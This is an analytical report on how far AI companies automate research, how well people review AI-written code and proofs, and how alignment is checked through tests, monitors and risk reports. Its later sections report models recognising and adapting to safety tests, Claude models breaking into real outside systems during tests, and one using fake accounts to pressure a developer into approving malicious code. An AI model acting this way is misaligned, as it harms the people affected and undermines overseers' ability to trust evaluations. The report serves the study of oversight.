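Use of agents at OpenAI has grown very quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the company's median researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten researchers used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

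OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures, which group tasks by how long a person would need:

| Length of task for a person | Completed without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. In October, agents still failed or needed a person to step in on most tasks of more than two hours. These results are consistent with OpenAI's position that people are still central to AI development.

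The nearest figure for Google DeepMind covers all of Google, where AI generates 50% of new code, according to a company statement that Chan and colleagues cite. Most of Google's programmers don't do AI research, and "generates" may include suggestions that a programmer accepted while typing. The figure therefore doesn't show that Google DeepMind automates less of its research than Anthropic does.

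### What companies disclose about review and understanding

No major AI company appears to publish what share of its research output people have read, or what share they understand. Some may have these figures privately.

Two published measures come close to showing how much of the research people still do and read. Anthropic describes its second measurement as its ability to oversee agents' actions and intervene in them. This helps catch an agent that deletes files or attacks a server, but a company could be able to stop any action even if nobody there had read the resulting research. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, has a section on where researchers spend their time. That is closer to measuring people's involvement, but the hours they spend on review don't directly show what share of the work they review.

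Without a published number, one can still estimate how much reading the growth in code would require. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent four hours a day writing code and one hour reviewing her colleagues' code. Her team now merges eight times as much code per person. If she still reviews for an hour, each line gets an eighth of the attention it used to get, and if she stops writing code and reviews for five hours, it gets five-eighths. To give each line as much attention as before, she would have to review for eight hours a day, which would leave no time to direct the agents. These hours are invented, and Claude's code may be wordier than hers, which would let her skim some of it.

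Evidence about how well people still understand their work is mostly anecdotal. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another said that the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other created "a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude doesn't. In separate Anthropic research on how its engineers work, one engineer said that junior colleagues now came to them with questions less often.

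OpenAI has noticed the same change. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. OpenAI rightly presents this as removing a bottleneck, but if an agent fixes a broken experiment, there may be nobody who knows how it failed. When a researcher took the problem to a colleague, both of them learned that.

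### Metrics that could fill the gap

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking automated research. Some, such as benchmark scores, come from experiments on AI systems. Others come from staff surveys, records of daily work, and facts about the organisation such as headcount and spending on chips. Three metrics relate most directly to what people review and understand.

*Retrospective checks of oversight* would come closest to measuring the share of AI-made work that people review. A company would randomly sample that work, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each piece, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, what kind of review that was, how much AI had helped, and which defects were found and when. The company could then compare defect rates at different levels of review.

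Comparing defects in reviewed and unreviewed work could easily mislead. Companies tend to review the riskiest work most carefully, so reviewed work might contain more defects than unreviewed work even if the review was excellent. "Reviewed" might mean a detailed audit at one company and a quick look at another. Existing tests may also catch typical human mistakes better than typical AI mistakes. Experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a research paper, and a defect may not emerge until long after publication.

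*Researcher time allocation* would use software to sort what is on researchers' screens into activities such as writing code, analysing results, directing agents and reviewing their output. This would show how much time people spend on oversight, but it can't distinguish an hour of close reading from an hour of scrolling, and it misses problems that researchers work out away from their screens. An increase in review time can also be misleading. If reviewing goes from 10% to 20% of the working week while output grows eightfold, each piece of work gets a quarter as much review time as before.

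*AI use in high-stakes decisions* proposes surveying staff each time a company launches a large training run, divides computing power between teams or releases a model. Staff would say whether AI had produced the options, analysed the evidence, drafted the memo or made a recommendation they adopted with little change. They would also describe their oversight of the AI. Their answers would be subjective, and they might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. A director who chooses between three plans that an agent wrote can truthfully say that a person made the decision, even though the agent decided which plans she saw.

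None of the three measures understanding itself, as the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would.

Companies also have less reason to publish these numbers than figures on how much AI does. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to share them voluntarily, for marketing and recruitment, whereas a record of defects could expose poor oversight. They suggest companies could give the more sensitive metrics only to auditors or governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

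Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Without building any new tools, they could make a first estimate of the share of merged changes that someone has read. Checking 100 merged changes picked at random would give them that share to within about ten percentage points.

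## How well people review code written by AI

AI companies don't publish how much of their AI-written code people review, but one ordinary software company let researchers measure this. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the share that developers undid had not risen. In experiments on individual programmers, however, people who had AI write their code often understood it less well.

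### Who reviewed the extra code

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by comparing against coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, among both users and non-users, and they can't tell how much of it AI caused.

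The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to deal with, and the median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61. AI took over much of the reviewing:

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
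| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the period, people approved about half of all changes without writing anything. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but silently approved about twice as many as before.

These are shares of a total that grew to 3.1 times its earlier size. The number of changes that got a human comment rose by about two-thirds, but the company's reviewers did not keep up, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

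AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. Across the company, waiting times rose during 2025, until a tenth of changes took more than 66 hours from start to finish, and then fell. But changes that received a human comment never returned to their earlier speed. The slowest tenth of those took over 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Human review had begun to limit the company's speed, and the company responded by skipping much of it, which brought overall waiting times down.

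### What a low rate of undone changes can show

He and colleagues also checked whether developers repaired changes without undoing them. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code. They were also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than fixing AI's mistakes.

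This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If many of the changes that no person reviewed had been badly broken, developers would have had to undo or repair more of them.

The rate is much weaker evidence about subtler faults because, like the Claude Code team's figures, it reflects only problems that somebody notices, not undiscovered security holes. The company may also have used AI for safer changes. He and his colleagues accept that they can't rule out a loss of quality, because their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

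### Why so little of the extra code reaches a release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They then added up the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

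| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of software development combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort, so the effort needed to review changes and prepare releases limits the gains from writing code faster.

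The explanation is plausible, but Demirer and colleagues inferred the bottleneck from the pattern and didn't time any reviews. Their model also assumes that unless a stage is fully automated, AI output is useless until a person reviews it. But the company that He and colleagues studied merged about a third of its changes without human review. Other things could produce a similar pattern. AI writes wordier code, some projects release on a fixed schedule, and developers may not have 2.5 times as many ideas worth releasing. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use didn't, which suggests that good ideas or willing users are also scarce.

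### Reviewing in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues provide the closest field evidence on AI research, from an analysis of open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, and a somewhat smaller share of changes with it. But for changes without detected AI use, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate, and for AI-assisted changes they fell to 36%. For accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes that people reviewed fell below 30%.

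A contributor who writes 2.8 times as much code and gets 46% as many comments per line receives about 1.3 times as many comments in total. This rough calculation resembles what happened at the software company. Reviewers seem to be doing more work overall while giving each line less attention.

Other studies of open-source projects also find that people review some AI-written changes at length and others not at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code, and other research showing that many AI-generated changes get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code, who probably knew it least, got such changes approved faster and with less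 scrutiny than core members did. When people worked without AI, the opposite was true.

### Do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiment. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to build two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and gave one group an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

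How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had one. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. Participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been better learners.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 participants, including students and professional developers, each wrote one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted small errors in both programs, such as a number that was off by one, and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves, and took 20% less time. The gap is modest, but the programs were short enough to reread in minutes. Participants who relied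 heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task did significantly worse.

Coding agents may have a larger effect than chatbots because they leave people less to do. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

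Some experiments found no loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers working on an existing codebase finished a task in half the time with GitHub's Copilot assistant, and their understanding of the codebase didn't change significantly. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who had AI help while reading code scored 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz, compared with 3.23 without it. However, their reaction times were slower with AI help, which suggested a higher mental workload.

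*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds that AI's effect on what people can do unaided ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive, apparently depending on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. No study in the review randomly assigned who did the thinking, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could learn a lot by questioning an agent about its experiment, but not by accepting its conclusion, even though accepting it saves the most time.

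### How often reviewers catch defects

People can only catch defects in code that they read. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), students working with coding agents reported reading a median of 30% of the generated code before saving it to their projects. Professionals have more at stake than these students did, but they also find it hard to review more thoroughly.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled parts, yet their eye movements didn't suggest a closer inspection. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the reviewers found. The longer review times at the software company therefore don't necessarily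 mean that its reviewers were more careful.

Help from AI doesn't necessarily lead reviewers to the most serious problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review as a starting point. Those who had one concentrated on the places it flagged. They found more minor issues but didn't find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

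AI reviewers have improved a lot since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging, and 64.2% of those found only afterwards.

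The second figure is more impressive, because any review of the change had already missed those bugs. But the test can't show whether AI reviews better than people, because the groups were defined so that people had caught all of the first and none of the second before merging. The agents also did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the program. On 800 changes to a large company's private code, scores fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

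There is much less evidence about scientific code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test that the pipeline's developers built because they knew of no established one. They planted 65 defects in their own software, such as reversing a sign or mixing up degrees and radians. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of them.

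This is encouraging, because a reversed sign in a scientific calculation can give a wrong answer that looks reasonable. But the test included only 65 defects, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 8%. Eleven of the defects came from objections the AI reviewer had raised in earlier work, which probably made them easier for it to catch. Results also varied widely between reviewer models. Of the 47 defects that got past the automatic checks, different models caught between 31 and 46, and they wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect.

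### How quality can hold up while understanding declines

The field studies measure how often changes are undone, which depends on whether the code works, while the experiments use quizzes to test whether a person knows why it works. One participant in *Faster but Not Wiser* passed all 13 of the task's tests, so the change would count as a success in a company's records, but the participant then scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

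Companies also have tests and automated reviewers, which can catch many ordinary mistakes even if nobody understands the code. Better models make fewer of these mistakes in the first place. These defences may make up for weaker human review, at least for the kinds of fault they were built to find.

Developers most need to understand code later, when something unexpected breaks or the design has to change. The software company's developers had worked on much of its code before AI wrote most of it, and could still draw on what they had learned. The study ended ten months after the company set its target, which may be too soon to see that knowledge fade. But the experiments mostly involved students or junior engineers, short tasks and weaker AI tools, so they may overstate how much understanding experienced staff lose.

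Neither kind of study is good at detecting rare, severe errors. Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a flaw that could cause a disaster. The 196,212 changes in the study by He and colleagues would include about 20 such flaws, and some might go unnoticed for years. Even if developers found and undid every one, the share of changes undone would barely rise, for example from 2% to 2.01%.

An experiment with 35 people is too small for such a flaw to turn up unless the experimenters plant it. They then have to choose a flaw that participants could find in a few minutes, and participants who have been told to look for errors know that there is something to find. A reviewer at work doesn't know whether a change contains an error, and may have approved hundreds of sound changes since the last bad one.

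### Does this apply to research code?

The pressure on reviewers probably applies to AI research too, since AI companies use the same kinds of tools and their output is growing even faster. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The results on learning may also apply. AI researchers are more experienced than the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but they often work on things that are new to them.

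The finding that quality held up is harder to apply to research. Developers work on commercial software for years, which gives them time to find its faults. Researchers may run an experiment's code once and never return to it, so a low rate of reverted changes would be very weak evidence of quality.

Suppose an agent writes a script that tests whether a new model deceives its users. To save memory, the script leaves out the longest conversations, which happen to contain most of the deception. The script runs without errors and reports that the model is almost always honest. People are less likely to check the code after a welcome result than after a disappointing one. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to ask which conversations the test should include, which requires understanding the experiment as well as the code.

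Mistakes in capability research are more likely to show up on their own, usually as disappointing scores, so the field results are a better guide to capability research than to alignment verification. A company could cut human review, see no rise in failures in its products or training runs, and reasonably conclude that the review had been unnecessary there. If it then cut human review of its safety tests, those failure rates would not reveal a mistake like the one in the script.

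## Mathematics in 2026: proofs checked before they were understood

At the software company, tests and AI reviewers made up for some of the reading that people stopped doing. Mathematicians have a much stronger substitute, because a program can check every step of a proof, however long. Mathematics is also the clearest case so far of research output growing faster than people can read it.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

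On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

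If a specialist needs two weeks to check a paper properly, one person would need almost 28 years to check all 722. OpenAI had warned that some results might have problems, and the first problems emerged within a day. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors.

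Three papers out of 722 is a low rate, but errors could spread the same way in AI research, where agents also build on each other's results. Other papers in the release also depend on each other. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof relies on two other new results from the release.

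None of the three withdrawn papers came with code for the proof checker Lean, though about 45% of the 722 did. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a much smaller set that OpenAI released in August. People prepared those ten manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then produced a Lean proof for each. In two months, the number of papers with Lean code rose from ten to about 325, but the share fell from 100% to about 45%. OpenAI says it will add more Lean proofs as it obtains them.

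### What a proof checker does

An ordinary published proof skips steps that an expert can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, regardless of who or what wrote it or whether anyone can follow it.

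Until recently, formal proofs took too long to write for most mathematicians to bother. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and half a million lines. Anthropic's agents wrote their 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At the pace of the Kepler project, that many lines would have taken about 520 years of work. AI-written proofs are wordy, and pruning cut another one from 500,000 lines to about 200,000. If Anthropic's proof shrank by the same proportion, it would still represent about 200 years of work at that pace.

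Individual mathematicians can now verify their own papers too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions, which require only a subscription to a leading AI model.

Formal checking can also be more reliable than the human reading it replaces. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra, and about a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof over several decades. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a Lean version produced by the company Axiom Math. While producing it, the team found an issue in one of the published arguments and had to take a different route.

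Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that could let a false proof through. Running a proof through a second, independent checker reduces that risk.

### What it leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that it is the statement people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is never equal to *cⁿ*. This is false in Lean, where zero is a natural number, because the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero.

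That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone tries to exclude zero but accidentally requires *a* to be less than zero. No natural number is less than zero, so the statement applies to nothing, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

The Lean code can also prove less than the paper does. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining checks will fail, but he complains that people haven't done them yet.

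The work this takes varies enormously. Leech and colleagues note that a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has a nine-line formal statement. That statement uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts have checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib.

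Even so, this saves a huge amount of reading. Cisco's reviewers caught far fewer defects when they read more than 500 lines an hour. At that speed, 5,600 lines would take about 11 hours, while the whole formal proof, at 43.1 million lines, would take more than 40 working years. Definitions this technical should be read much more slowly, but a few people could still check them in weeks. Yet as of November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

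Lean also leaves it to people to work out why a result holds. A mathematician who knows only that Lean accepted a proof can rely on the theorem and use it to prove others. To understand it, she also needs to know which idea makes the proof work and whether that idea could solve a different problem.

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The "misalignment" in the title is a conflict between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematicians. The proxy used to work well because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. A model can now produce the solution without anyone having had the insight.

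Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that mathematicians already accept proofs that no individual can fully absorb, and he cites the classification of finite simple groups. They do, but people wrote each part of the original proof of the classification and presumably understood what they wrote. When a model writes a proof, nobody may understand any part of it until someone chooses to study it. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI, which accepts that this work remains to be done.

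### How conferences and archives adapted

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded by testing whether authors understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The 2027 conference therefore limits each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Each submission needs a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining the work on camera. AI can help with the slides but can't give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

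This resembles the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies, but it is easier to pass, because an author could rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, whereas an auditor could ask questions the author hadn't prepared for. Watching the videos takes much less time than reading the papers. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so if the 99 members of the programme committee divided the videos among themselves and watched each one once, they would need about seven hours each, though reviewers don't have to watch them.

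The limit of five papers did not keep submissions down. The previous two conferences each received about 800, and the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules.

arXiv, the site where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before publication, limited the flow more bluntly. Its September submissions roughly doubled between 2016 and 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363. The latest figure generated nearly 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Since 1 October, each person can submit only two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures. telescoper (2026), a science blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit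 their papers.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, rather than on how much science people are doing. This accurately describes the drawback of keeping human review. arXiv has accepted the slower pace with no rival about to overtake it, but an AI company that made the same choice might have several such rivals.

AI companies have been less willing to slow down. On 29 September, an independent advisory group of mathematicians asked AI labs to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. A week later, OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts from a private model. It said it had drawn on the group's advice. It published average computing costs but gave the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

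### Which parts of AI research resemble mathematics

When mathematicians can state exactly what they want proved, checking can keep up with AI's output even though people's understanding lags behind. Some of OpenAI's papers still lack formal proofs, but AI can write those too. A theorem holds in every case it covers, so people can safely build on it even if nobody understands it.

Most AI research reports experimental results, which no proof checker can certify, and its volume is growing even faster. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to figures that STOC cites.

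A more basic problem for alignment verification is that researchers have no agreed formal statement to check. The definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups are long, but mathematicians had settled what they meant decades ago. Researchers have not reached similar agreement on what it means for a model to deceive someone or to have the intended aims. Developers use tests instead, and a test that the model recognises can be too easy to pass, just as a badly stated theorem can be too easy to prove.

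Much of AI research, however, arguably has clearer goals than this. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and then proved that the new code was correct for every possible input. Correctness is easy to define here, since compressing and then decompressing a file should give back the original. In AI research, speeding up an existing calculation has a similarly clear goal, and some safety work may too. For example, it is much easier to specify that a program must never let an agent reach the internet than to specify what goals the agent should have.

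Accuracy on a fixed test is weaker evidence than a proof, but people can also check it without understanding how a model achieved it. They only need to run the model again and make sure it hasn't seen the answers. Tasks with such clear goals belong mostly to capability research, however, so this kind of checking helps most with the work that companies already find easiest to automate.

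## How alignment is checked today, and whether AI can take over

No proof checker can confirm that a model has the aims its developers intended, so AI companies rely on weaker evidence. They test how the model behaves, monitor it while it works, study its internal activity, and argue in a written report that it is safe. AI already does much of this work. If it could do all of it, as fast and as well as it does research, automating research wouldn't necessarily widen the oversight gap. This possibility is the strongest objection to the claim that automation makes fast takeoff and failed verification more likely to occur together.

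### What companies look at

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation where bad aims might show. For example, a tester might set a task that the model can't complete honestly, then see whether it admits failure or fakes a result. Some tests use a fixed list of such situations. In others, an AI auditor adapts the situation to what the model does. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses both kinds, and also monitors its models during training and internal use.

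Monitoring covers what a model actually does, including in situations that nobody thought to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the degree that its actions, outputs and other evidence show whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads what an agent does and writes, and can block an action or alert a person. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that the reasoning that models write out is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

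AI can monitor far more model activity than people could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model read and did) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. One person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 380 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

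But an earlier search by AI agents had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four. The search gave no sign that it was incomplete. Anthropic discovered the omission while gathering records to share with METR, and only because outsiders had asked to see them.

Researchers also study model internals. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and researchers can sometimes link patterns in those numbers to ideas such as "this is a test". These patterns can reveal things the model doesn't write, such as Claude Mythos Preview's suspicions. But researchers find only the patterns they have learned to recognise, so failing to find a known warning sign is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

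### The case in a risk report

A risk report combines this evidence into an argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic described the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low.

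Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. Roughly, the main ones are that:

- The models probably can't do much that is dangerous in secret.
- The flaws Anthropic knows about would do little harm.
- A severe unknown flaw that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.
- A severe unknown flaw that appears only in certain contexts would do little harm on average.
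- Safeguards would probably stop a flaw from causing a catastrophe.

These claims partly serve as backups for each other. If the tests missed a serious flaw, the model might still be unable to act on it unnoticed, or a safeguard might stop it. But if models became much better at acting in secret, Anthropic would have to depend more on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment could be wrong, for example because models are better at acting in secret than it believes, or because they change suddenly as they get larger.

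METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

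The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't, and it redacted nothing. A deeper investigation might have found better or worse evidence of alignment. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's evidence can't rule out that the models are misaligned, but they did not conclude that the models are misaligned.

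The low rating rests on the models' limited capabilities, which are only a temporary source of safety. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, models would be able to do serious harm in secret in a year. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, they will reach that point in six months, and Anthropic has half as long to find evidence of safety that doesn't depend on the models being weak. Automation can therefore bring takeoff closer and undermine the case for safety even if every existing check remains as good as it is now.

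Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model better behaved or just taught it to do well on the benchmark.

### When a model suspects a test

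Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is now very common. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave normally, but testers can't assume that it will. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If those tests are typical of its ordinary work, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. If the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and testers discount those, only 40 are left. Testers can then be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time.

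Experts can also draw different conclusions from the same tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of the evaluation.

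Companies can make their tests more realistic, for instance by giving a model plausible data and tool responses. That should help, but a more capable model will probably be better at noticing whatever is still artificial.

### AI as an extra reviewer

So the existing checks need a lot of improvement, and AI could do much of that work. The simplest example is Anthropic's automated code reviewer, which would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused incidents after the company's engineers missed them.

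Suppose engineers catch 60 of every 100 bugs. An AI reviewer that catches a third of the other 40 raises the total to about 73. But Anthropic's test didn't measure how well the AI would do without the engineers, because it included none of the 60 bugs they catch. A company that replaced its engineers with the AI because of this result might end up with fewer bugs or with more.

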